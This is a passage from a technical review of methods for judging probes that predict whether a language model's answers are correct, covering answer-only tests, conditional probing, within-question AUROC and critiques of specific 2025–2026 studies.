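If half the answers are hallucinated, b is 0.5 and the answer-only score is about 0.88. This is not very surprising, given how much the two kinds of answer differ in length. Magata and Shimomura also tested wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after seeing the question, the document and the right answer. In that test, the answer-only score was almost as high as the score with the full input.

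The effect was much weaker on TruthfulQA, which has short answers written by people and no document. Adding the question gave a modest but consistent improvement. Two further checks, one that shuffled the labels and one that replaced the answers with hashes (meaningless codes), indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers and not from a fault in the experiment.

The 80.6% measures how much of the score a probe can get from the answer alone, which may be more than the full-input probe gets from it. Suppose the same wrong answers are both long and in conflict with the document. The full-input probe could detect them entirely by the conflict, while a second probe trained only on the answers would do about as well by using length.

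### Answers the model wrote itself

When a model writes its own answers, no outside writer's style can give the label away, but a probe may still rely more on the answer than on how it fits the question. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, using 12 models and four question sets (PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions). They left out refusals and trained logistic regressions on hidden states at or near the answer.

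They had GPT-4o mark the words that carry the question's meaning, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". They then blocked attention from all later tokens to those words, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called an example question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not. The probe's estimates shifted greatly in the first group and hardly at all in the second. Blocking attention to random question words had little effect on either group.

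Next, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. Again, the probe's estimates changed a lot for question-anchored examples and very little for the others. Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and tended to be about more popular entities. Luo and colleagues conclude that a probe's signal depends on the link between question and answer when the model knows the fact, and on patterns in the answer when it doesn't.

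A simpler explanation may be that their definition depends on whether the verdict flips. Imagine that a probe judges 400 of 1,000 answers correct, and that 80% of those 400 and 20% of the other 600 really are correct. Suppose also that the probe judges every answer wrong without the question. The 400 "correct" verdicts then flip, so those examples count as question-anchored, and the model's accuracy on them is 80%. The other 600 verdicts stay the same, so those examples count as answer-anchored, and the model's accuracy on them is 20%. The question-anchored group will also involve more popular entities, since models know more about them. All of this would happen even if the answers alone contained no information about correctness.

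The same problem affects another result from Luo and colleagues. A second classifier could predict from the original hidden states which group an example belonged to, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 on three models, and they describe this as self-awareness. But the probe's original verdict comes from those same states, so if the verdict largely determines the group, the group will be easy to predict.

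One way to settle this would be to compare the two groups separately among answers the probe first judged correct and among those it first judged wrong. Another would be to measure whether the answer-only estimates separate right answers from wrong ones within the answer-anchored group, since an estimate can be stable but uninformative. Luo and colleagues have some evidence that their distinction is useful in practice. A detector that adjusts attention to the question according to the predicted group raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.887 to 0.940 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.791 on Natural Questions, but it also trains extra parameters, which could account for some of the gain.

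### Artifact or evidence

Whether a cue in the answer's text is an artifact depends partly on whether it will still be there when someone uses the probe. The style of deliberately wrong answers will be missing, because a deployed model isn't trying to hallucinate. A probe that learned this style will probably fail in use, and its score doesn't measure the model's self-knowledge.

If a model's own wrong answers tend to be vague or long-winded, though, the cue will still be present when the probe is used. It is then real evidence of error, but anyone who reads the answer can see it.

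A model's own answers can also contain cues that have little to do with the quality of its reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested this on long chains of reasoning by replacing the final answer with the correct one or deleting the steps where the answer is stated. A detector that evaluates the reasoning should work about as well after these changes. Across four benchmarks and five models, many detectors depended heavily on the final answer or how it was presented.

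Hidden states can reflect a model's knowledge about an answer even when the question is hidden. For example, one wrong answer in HaluBench places 750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue in Albany. The answer repeats everything important in the question, so hiding the question removes almost nothing, and a model that has learned Manhattan's streets could still represent the sentence as false. A high answer-only score from hidden states might therefore reflect knowledge. But if a text-only baseline does equally well on the same answers, the score can be explained without the model's knowledge.

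### The answer-only test

The test needs the questions, the answers, any source documents and enough computing power to run the model two or three times on each answer. The same precautions apply when choosing wrong answers to pair with right answers to the same question.

1. Find out who wrote the answers, using the paper that introduced the dataset, since later papers may describe it wrongly. If the probed model didn't write them, have it answer the same questions, grade its answers and report the probe's score on both sets.
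2. Train a text-only baseline on the answers, with features such as length, negation, hedging and TF-IDF. It should see neither the question nor the reference answer. Put all answers to one question in the same split, so that neither the baseline nor the probe can exploit the overlap.
3. Save the hidden state at the same answer token for each input: the answer alone, the answer with its question, and both with the document if there is one. Train a separate probe on each, choosing the layer on validation data every time.
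4. Calculate the share of the signal that the answer provides, (A − 0.5)/(F − 0.5), where A is the answer-only AUROC and F the AUROC with the full input. With A at 0.74 and F at 0.80, the share is 80%. If F is close to 0.5, the ratio becomes unstable and it is better to report the two scores.
5. Test whether the original probe uses the question. Without retraining it, give each answer a randomly chosen question of the same type, along with that question's document, and score the probe against the old labels. Nearly all the answers are now wrong, so a probe that checks the answer against the question should fall to about 0.5. If its score stays high, it is mostly reading the answer. Swapping questions also keeps the input in its usual format, which deleting them does not.
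6. Repeat step 3 with shuffled labels, then with each answer replaced by a random code. Both should give about 0.5. A higher score points to a leak, such as duplicate questions in the training and test sets.
7. If the answers restate their questions, cut them down to the words that actually answer, such as "Albany", and repeat steps 2 to 4. If the hidden states still clearly beat the text baseline on these short answers, the model is contributing something beyond the features in that baseline. This could be as simple as recognizing that some answers are more common than others.

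## Measuring what hidden states add to a baseline

A probe can score lower than a text-only baseline and still use information that the baseline lacks, so the method of comparison matters. The simplest method is to subtract one score from the other, as Seo and colleagues do with the AQE. A researcher can instead give one classifier both the baseline's features and the hidden states, then measure how much better it predicts than a classifier with the baseline's features alone. A third option is to use regression to remove a feature such as prompt length from the hidden states (residualization), then train a probe on what remains.

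### Why subtraction misleads

Suppose a baseline and a probe both have an AUROC of 0.80. The probe could be using the same information as the baseline or entirely different information. If the information is the same, combining the two does not improve prediction.

A simple model shows what happens if it is different. Assume that each score follows a normal distribution among correct answers and another with the same spread among incorrect ones, and that the two averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

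AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a d of 1.19. If the two scores are independent among correct answers and also among incorrect ones, their best combination has a separation of √(1.19² + 1.19²) = 1.68, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. The probe seems to add only 0.08, although it is exactly as informative as the baseline. Over a baseline of 0.95, the same probe would add less than 0.02.

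This is a special case of a formula for combining medical tests from *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper simulates three tests with AUROCs of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.77. Their combined AUROC is only 0.86 because the tests are correlated. If they were independent, the formula would give 0.93. Probes and text baselines probably overlap too, so 0.88 is only an illustration.

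In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to recall its official identifier. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task was multiple choice. The baseline combined the prompt, the answer's text and format, the model's token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated answers. The table gives AUROCs, with differences computed from the unrounded scores.

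| Model and task | Baseline | Probe | Probe − baseline | Both together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | −0.045 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | −0.056 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | +0.009 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | +0.045 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On identifiers, the hidden states improve the prediction in all four cases, even though subtraction suggests that they add nothing. Every 95% interval for the gain lies above zero.

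Li and colleagues conclude that a strong probe may add little to a good baseline, and they note that a baseline of 0.989 leaves almost no room to improve. This ceiling may explain nearly all of the difference in gains between the tasks. Under the normal model, an independent signal would need an AUROC of about 0.70 to produce the gain in each of the four cases, even though the largest gain is more than 30 times the smallest. This estimate is rough, because scores so close to the ceiling are unlikely to be normally distributed, but it is a good reason not to compare raw gains across baselines of different strength.

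### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) gave the combined comparison a name and a theory in *Conditional probing*. They train one probe on the baseline features B joined to the hidden state h, and another on B joined to a row of zeros:

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Perf is performance on test data, and the zeros only keep the two inputs the same size. If performance is measured by prediction loss, the gain is an estimate of

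H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h),

where Y is the correctness label and H is the average of −log p, with p the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The gain is thus the drop in loss when the classifier also sees the hidden states.

In the made-up dataset from the start, the model gets 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right. A classifier that uses only the question type has a loss of 0.72 bits per question. Suppose the hidden states also split the easy questions into two halves, which the model answers correctly 95% and 65% of the time, and the hard ones into halves with rates of 35% and 5%. Using this split lowers the loss to 0.61 bits, a gain of 0.11, and raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.875. Unlike AUROC, loss penalizes poor calibration, so an overconfident probe can have a negative gain even if it ranks the answers better than the baseline does.

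Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing to study grammar. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a baseline given only the word predicts part of speech very well. A representation that captured only the ambiguous cases would score lower than this baseline, even though it contained exactly the information the baseline lacked. In the language model RoBERTa, subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that faded was mostly available from the word alone, and that the rest lasted much deeper into the model.

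The gain also depends on the classifier used for the baseline. A pre-answer hidden state is computed entirely from the question's text, so a classifier with the model's weights and unlimited computing power could recover everything in it. Hidden states can add information only when the baseline classifier is more limited than this, and a weak text classifier inflates the gain, as it does with the AQE.

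### What random labels test

The control task, an older check, sounds similar but tests how well a probe can memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

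A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the representation, because the network could learn almost any labels from the same input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task may be trivial, since a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve most of it by repeating the label that each word had in training.

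Control tasks don't detect shortcuts. Random labels have no connection to whether a question is yes/no, so a probe that relies entirely on that format will fail the control task, succeed on the real labels and look highly selective. Conditional probing would reveal this shortcut if the baseline included the question's format. For correctness probes, the closest equivalent to a control task would be to give each subject or question template a random label. A probe that could predict those labels on test questions would be able to memorize subjects or templates.

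### Removing prompt length from the hidden states

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* is a careful example of residualization. It predicts whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at a programming problem will pass its tests. It uses only the training problems to fit the regressions that remove prompt length and to choose the layer, and it repeats the whole procedure for 50 random splits of its 444 problems.

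The correction lowers the probe's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842. Length alone reaches 0.657, and three models that use length more flexibly, including a random forest, did no better. Length therefore can't be the main reason the probe works, even if its relationship with correctness is nonlinear.

Once length has been removed from the hidden states, the corrected probe's score of 0.842 should be compared with chance, which is 0.5. Even a score of 0.60 would show that the states contain something besides length, although it would be below the length baseline of 0.657. The study instead emphasizes the gap between 0.842 and 0.657, which again subtracts one score from another.

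The reported margin of ±0.010 on the corrected score is also too narrow for predicting performance on new problems, because it measures how much the average varies across overlapping splits of the same 444 problems. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC gives about ±0.035 for a dataset of this size, which is still far too small to change the main result.

Removing a single feature from the hidden state with a linear fit can leave a lot of information about that feature behind. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 for short and medium prompts and 1 for long ones, with equally many of each. The best straight-line fit on length predicts −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6 for short, medium and long prompts. Subtracting these predictions leaves 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6, so a probe can still tell medium prompts from the others.

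Features other than length are a bigger concern. The problems are divided into easy, medium and hard tiers, but the study has no baseline that includes the tier. A probe that recognized only the tier could easily pass the length test, unless length largely determines the tier. The 0.842 is good evidence against the length shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the model's states contain more than how hard the problem looks to a reader.

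Another option is to correct the probe's output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) takes a probe's log odds of correctness and regresses out the length of the reasoning, the problem's difficulty and source, the length of the answer, and whether the answer is a number. This is easier than correcting thousands of hidden-state values. But the probe was trained with the shortcuts available, so it may not use weaker evidence that it would have used without them. A poor score after this correction doesn't show that the hidden states lack such evidence.

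### How false gains arise

A weak baseline can make almost any probe look useful. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model's correct answer to a competition mathematics problem would survive rewording or an added contradiction. This target differs from correctness, but comparing a probe with a baseline raises the same issues. They trained probes on 497 other problems to predict how long a model would reason, treated that length as a measure of difficulty, and predicted that answers to easier problems would survive.

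The difficulty probe was right on 28 of 34 labeled cases. Predicting from problem length was right on 24, and always giving the same prediction for each model was right on 18. On a separate set of 14 cases, the probe was right on 10, while predicting from familiarity, measured by the probability the model assigned to the problem's wording, was right on 8 or 9. Ishraq and colleagues credit the probe's higher accuracy to the hidden states.

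Their own further tests cast doubt on this. A TF-IDF model trained on the same 497 problems had an AUROC of 0.871 on the 34 cases, almost equal to the probe's 0.883. They acknowledge that 34 cases are too few to distinguish the two, but point out that the probe predicted reasoning length much better on held-out problems. That is good evidence that hidden states contain more information about difficulty than word counts do, but it doesn't show that the extra information helps predict which answers survive. Twelve surface features explained about half of the variation in the probe's score, and the remaining variation had an AUROC of only 0.642.

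The other common errors also appear in recent studies:

- **Choosing the best layer.** Ishraq and colleagues found this error in the probe that the organizers of their competition supplied. Its reported accuracy was 58.4%, but the average across layers was 50.1%, and choosing the layer on separate data gave 55.2%.
- **Splitting related questions.** Li and colleagues kept all answers to one prompt together, but the same identifiers appeared under different prompts. When they turned each identifier into a statement that it exists, about 94% of the test statements had an exact copy in the training data. The identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983, so both the baseline and the probe may have memorized which identifiers are fake. Li and colleagues say that their data can't support an estimate for unseen identifiers.
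- **Losing the baseline in the combined model.** A hidden state has thousands of numbers and a baseline may have five. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that compressing them together almost erased the baseline's features, so the "combined" probe was really using hidden states alone.
- **Ignoring wide intervals.** The 95% interval for Ishraq and colleagues' AUROC of 0.883 runs from 0.71 to 1.00. They estimate that most of their tests had only a 14 to 53% chance of detecting effects as large as the ones they observed, so their negative results are weak evidence too.

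Li and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal feature counts by training a separate classifier on each kind of baseline information and another on the hidden states, then combining only the classifiers' scores. They train the combining model on scores for questions that the individual classifiers didn't train on. Otherwise it would give too much weight to whichever classifier had memorized the most.

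Researchers can put an interval around the gain by resampling the test questions with replacement thousands of times, recomputing the gain each time and taking the middle 95% of the results. They should keep all answers to the same question together. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (Enserro and Miller, 2025) found this kind of interval the most reliable in simulations. The widely used DeLong test is unsuitable here because it assumes a normal distribution, and that assumption fails when one model contains the other and the added predictor is useless. Resampling fixed predictions misses the variation from retraining the probe, so the resampled intervals may be somewhat narrow.

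Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) argue in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* that researchers should test a new predictor once, within the combined model, without a second test on the difference in AUROC. Their advice concerns adding one predictor, so hidden states would first have to be reduced to a single probe score, computed on held-out questions. The AUROC gain is still worth reporting as a measure of how much the hidden states add.

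### Controlling for too much

A stronger baseline can remove part of the knowledge that the researcher is looking for, a problem statisticians call over-control. When Li and colleagues took the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers out of the baseline for Qwen's multiple-choice questions, the baseline's AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined prediction got slightly worse.

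Which gain is relevant depends on the question. For a company that already records token probabilities, hidden states add 0.029. For a researcher who wants to know whether the states contain more information than the text, 0.257 is the better estimate. The model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, and these probabilities partly reflect its confidence. If a probe adds nothing to them, the model may still have self-knowledge that its outputs already reveal. But 0.257 is probably too high, because the baseline without token probabilities relies on word counts from only 1,750 questions.

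By contrast, adding Llama's full written response to the baseline is a fair correction for this purpose, because anyone can read the response. This correction reduced the gain on multiple-choice questions from 0.060 to 0.039.

Over-control is harder to recognize when the feature describes the question. In ConfabQA, the strongest baseline on the full benchmark uses labels for whether each fact is well known, obscure or too recent. Kazei calls this a "difficulty oracle" because the categories explain most of the variation in correctness by design. A model's internal signal that a fact is obscure is arguably part of its self-knowledge, but a probe that reads this signal gets no credit beyond what the category label already provides. The 2.4-point margin over this baseline therefore measures only how much the hidden states help distinguish questions within a category.

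This also affects how to read Kazei's comparison with refusals. The same hidden states beat TF-IDF by 7.4 points at predicting whether Qwen would refuse a question or make up an answer. Kazei suggests that the model has to represent its own decision to refuse, but needn't represent whether its answer matches the world. That may well be true, but the correctness probe also beat TF-IDF, by 5.7 points. Most of the gap between 7.4 points for refusals and 2.4 for correctness appears only after adding features such as the category to the baseline, which may remove some self-knowledge along with the shortcuts.

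Page views can also cause the opposite problem. They measure a model's familiarity with a subject imperfectly, so hidden states may add to them just by measuring familiarity better. The same baseline can thus remove some of the self-knowledge that comes from familiarity and leave some of the shortcut in place, and no statistical test can measure how much of each has happened. Reporting the gain at several stages is more informative, starting with a baseline of the question's text and adding popularity, the answer's text, and the model's own confidence in turn. If the gain disappears when popularity is added, the probe was probably reading familiarity, but if it disappears only when confidence is added, the probe was reading something the model already expresses in its token probabilities.

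## Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question

No list of question features is complete, so a probe that beats a strong baseline may still be reading some aspect of difficulty that the baseline omits. The within-question test avoids this problem by holding the question fixed. A researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and counts how often the probe gives the right answer the higher score, with half credit for ties. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does any predictor that uses only the question, because it gives every answer to that question the same score.

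### Why an ordinary AUROC hides the result

An ordinary AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, whichever questions they belong to. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ · (within-question AUROC) + (1 − λ) · (between-question AUROC),

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. Many studies collect one answer per question. In that case λ is zero, and the AUROC contains no within-question comparisons at all.

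Sampling more answers per question barely reduces the share of right–wrong pairs that compare answers to different questions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected many answers per question from five reasoning models, and 99.05% of the right–wrong pairs still compared different questions. The paper studies token-level certainty rather than probes. One of its measures, the gap between the scores of the model's most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, put 80.1% of different-question pairs in the right order but only 58.3% of same-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799. Ordering every same-question pair correctly would have raised it only to 0.803 if the order of the different-question pairs stayed the same.

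A confidence score can be well calibrated across questions but barely distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of getting such scores from nine models. Having the model rate its answer 0 or 1 gave the best-calibrated scores after rescaling, but these favored the right answer in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. The probability that the model assigned to the rating 1 was less well calibrated but favored the right answer in 62.3% of pairs.

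Scores also depend on how a study treats ties and weights questions. The formula that Taubenfeld and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so a predictor that sees only the question, and therefore ties on every pair, would score 0 instead of 0.5. Counting every pair equally gives more weight to questions whose answers split evenly between right and wrong. With 256 answers per question, a question with 128 wrong answers supplies 16,384 pairs, while one with 18 wrong answers supplies 4,284. In their main results, Zhou and colleagues instead compute a score for each question and average the scores.

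### What the test removes, leaves and discards

The test controls for everything that is the same for all answers to a question, such as the question's difficulty, domain, format and length and the popularity of its subject, even if nobody has measured or identified it. It doesn't control for features that vary between answers, such as length, wording, the popularity of the answer given and how soon the model states it, or for grading errors, including any bias against long answers. The probe therefore still has to beat a text-only baseline on the same pairs.

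Like a strong baseline, the test may remove some of the model's self-knowledge. Suppose the model has an accurate internal signal that it knows nothing about an obscure singer. A probe that reads only this signal will rate every answer about her equally low, so it will score 0.5.

The test can't assess a pre-answer probe, which always scores exactly 0.5 because it reads a state from before the samples start to differ. Assessing such a probe requires comparing it with question-text and popularity baselines.

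Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong drop out. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that n independent samples include both a right and a wrong answer is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, four samples have an 87.5% chance of including both right and wrong answers when p is 0.5, but only an 18.5% chance when p is 0.95. Zhou and colleagues could use 865 of their 1,290 combinations of model and question. The test therefore provides little evidence about mistakes that a model repeats every time, which may be the ones a user most needs to catch.

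### A probe that scored 0.85 and then 0.50

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reported that a probe could predict, after four tokens of reasoning, whether a model would solve a problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut built a close copy of this probe using public data: 128 competition mathematics problems with 256 solutions to each from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The copy reached an AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions, its within-question AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. The within-question AUROC stayed close to chance at all ten points Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens.

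Differences in problem difficulty can easily explain the probe's original score. Bulut also predicted whether each solution was correct from the share of the problem's other solutions that were correct, without using the text of the problem or the solution. This method scored 0.981 on the data where the probe had scored 0.849.

A probe trained across questions might learn how hard each question is and ignore weaker signs of whether a particular attempt is right. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the states of its solutions and trained a new probe on the differences. The new probe was at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32, so the states contained a little information about the attempt. Probes trained separately on each problem found a strong early signal in only three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the wrong solutions were four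 to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

These results are good evidence against treating the 0.849 as a measure of how well the probe predicts an attempt's outcome. They don't rule out a weak signal, partly because Bulut recomputed the hidden states with a compressed copy of the model.

### Reading the first 48 tokens of reasoning

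In the November 2026 version of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin did find a within-question signal early in the reasoning. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Each question gives some facts and rules, such as "If the engine starts, then it is raining", and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model wrote four answers to each question.

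Earlier versions of the study read the hidden states up to the line where the model gives its final answer. This was too late, because the model had already stated the correct conclusion in its reasoning in 56% of the responses Kirin checked. Kirin therefore moved the cutoff to 48 tokens, the longest one tried at which at least 75% of the training responses hadn't yet stated an answer, and excluded the responses that had. Kirin didn't use the grades to choose the cutoff.

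On the first set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence. The difference looks large mainly because token confidence was barely better than guessing. Proof depth (the number of rules the model has to apply) and prompt length together reached 0.686.

The reported gain from adding the hidden states to token confidence, 0.243, was just the difference between 0.758 and 0.515. It resulted from the compression error mentioned earlier, which left the baseline features with only 0.011% of the weight in one dataset. Kirin fixed the error by compressing only the hidden states and adding the other features afterwards. When the baseline included proof depth and prompt length, the gain fell to 0.073, and its interval included zero.

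Kirin then fixed the main analysis before generating a second set of 1,164 harder questions. The new baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question, including its proof depth and which option was correct. Kirin also compared the probe with three models given only the prompt and the same 48 tokens of text. Two were language models fine-tuned for the task, and the third used TF-IDF.

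| Predictor, second set | AUROC across questions | Right answer ranked higher, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, reading the text | 0.701 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading the text | 0.651 | 62% |
| TF-IDF, reading the text | – | 75% |

Across questions, adding the hidden states to the baseline gained 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin calls this result unresolved. Whether the interval includes zero depends on the arbitrary way the software breaks ties when dividing the questions into folds. In 31 repeats of the analysis with random tie-breaking, the interval was entirely above zero 16 times.

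The baseline can fairly include the correct option because the hidden states contain it, even though nobody would know it when using the probe. In the first set, Kirin trained a separate probe to predict which option the model would choose. Among answers that turned out wrong, this probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17.4%. But when two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each answer's own choice only 54% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. It was apparently using information about the question rather than about the particular attempt, so its frequent choice of the correct option may not mean that the model knew the answer and failed to give it.

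Question difficulty can't explain the within-question result, because both answers in each pair belong to the same question. The 74% comes from 73 pairs of answers to 43 questions, with an interval of 64 to 83%. The result was 71% for all 237 pairs in the second set, each scored by a probe that hadn't trained on that question, and 68% for the 209 pairs in the first set.

Timing might explain much of the probe's success, however. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the model gave its final answer later in the right response than in the wrong one. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of the 185 pairs where the wrong answer came earlier, but in only 52% of the other 52 pairs. The margin of error on that second figure is at least 14 points either way, so some signal could remain. The model almost always gave its final answer after the 48 tokens that the probe read, so the probe couldn't observe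 the timing directly, but it may have detected that the model was rushing. If so, the probe's scores would still reflect something about the attempt, but not necessarily any judgment about whether the answer is right.

Much of the signal is also in the text. On the second set, DeBERTa and even the TF-IDF reader did about as well as the probe within questions. On the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa by 9.6 points when Kirin scored all the pairs, but on the smaller group of 57 test pairs, DeBERTa reached 75% and the probe 72%. The results show that early reasoning contains information about whether an attempt will succeed, but they give only weak evidence that a reader of the text would miss it.

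The result also hasn't carried over to other settings. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, with an interval of 45 to 61%. The model gets about 95% of these problems right, and only 93 of the 2,000 problems supplied usable pairs. For a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the figure was 57% on the logic questions, with an interval that also included 50%. Both tests are too imprecise to show that the signal is absent.

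A more basic problem with an earlier GSM8K test was that it allowed the model only 224 tokens. When Kirin checked this limit on 600 other problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as right. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were right. The original procedure had marked 747 of 2,400 answers wrong even though they were right, so a probe could do well by predicting which solutions would reach the token limit. The longer limit still affects the logic results, since 36% of answers in the second set reached 448 tokens and many had no final answer to grade. Right answers tended to come later, so the test may have lost some slow but correct attempts.

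A simpler way to judge several answers to the same question is to check whether they agree. Kirin built a baseline from this agreement, the question features, and the length and confidence of the finished answers. Adding the early probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept.

### Training a probe to judge the answer

A probe can also fail the within-question test because of its training data. Suppose a researcher collects one answer to each question and grades it. Most of the right answers will be about facts the model knows, and most of the wrong ones about facts it doesn't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inside-Out* that a probe could separate the two groups by detecting whether the model knows the fact, without learning to judge the answer. It would then give a high score to any answer about a known fact, even a wrong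 one.

Gekhman and colleagues' solution, knowledge-aware probing, is to train only on questions the model can probably answer. The right example is the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most likely next token. For the wrong example, they sample answers to the same question at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and pick one that is wrong. Each of the 2,000 training questions supplies one right and one wrong answer, so no feature of the question alone can predict the label. They didn't test whether ordinary training data would have produced a worse probe, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

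They used the probe to look for "hidden knowledge", meaning facts that a model's internal states reveal more reliably than its output probabilities do. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model grade them. They added the reference answer when it wasn't among the samples, which happened for 64% of the questions. Their measure, K, is the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher.

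One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones made eight pairs. The right answer had the higher probability in three of them. When the model was asked whether each answer was correct, the right answer got the higher probability of "yes" in five pairs. The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight.

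The probe had a higher average K than every output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. Its average advantage over the best of those scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These figures are relative, so a 40% advantage could mean a K of 0.70 compared with 0.50. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

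The practical gain was much smaller when the probe chose among answers the model had produced. Taking the sample that the probe scored highest out of the 1,000 gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for the most probable answer and 21.2% for the greedy answer. Much of the apparent hidden knowledge therefore concerns reference answers that the researchers supplied.

The training data may have introduced a new shortcut. All the right training answers matched the reference answer exactly, whereas the wrong ones were sampled at high temperature, which can produce odd wording. A probe could learn to prefer answers that look like standard database entries, as the reference answers added to the test do. This clue was probably weaker in the test, where the wrong answers were sampled at a lower temperature. An answer-only baseline on the same pairs would show how much this clue contributes,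 but Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe only with scores based on the model's own probabilities.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.887 without any training. This difference was generally larger for valid conclusions, but the model's threshold for answering "YES" was so low that invalid ones passed it too. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score difference.

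A bad threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to all of them leaves the order unchanged. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own answers, a baseline with ten features of the answer's text matched or beat the hidden-state probes, which is more worrying for *Inside-Out*.

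## Comparing with predictions made by another model

A text-only baseline built on word counts or a small sentence encoder may miss clues that a stronger model would detect, so another language model can be used instead. For example, a self-probe uses Llama's own hidden states to predict whether Llama will answer a question correctly. An external probe is trained on the same grades of Llama's answers but uses the hidden states that a different model, such as Gemma, computes for the same question. If the external probe predicts Llama's errors equally well, the self-probe's score is not evidence of privileged information, because Gemma has no access to anything inside Llama.

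A tie in AUROC doesn't prove that Llama's states contain no private information, because the two probes may reach the same score using different information. A win for the self-probe shows only that Llama's states were more useful than those of the external models the researcher tried. The self-probe may also win because Llama resembles itself more than any other model does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models are better at predicting the outputs of models that resemble them.

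### Fine-tuned models as predictors

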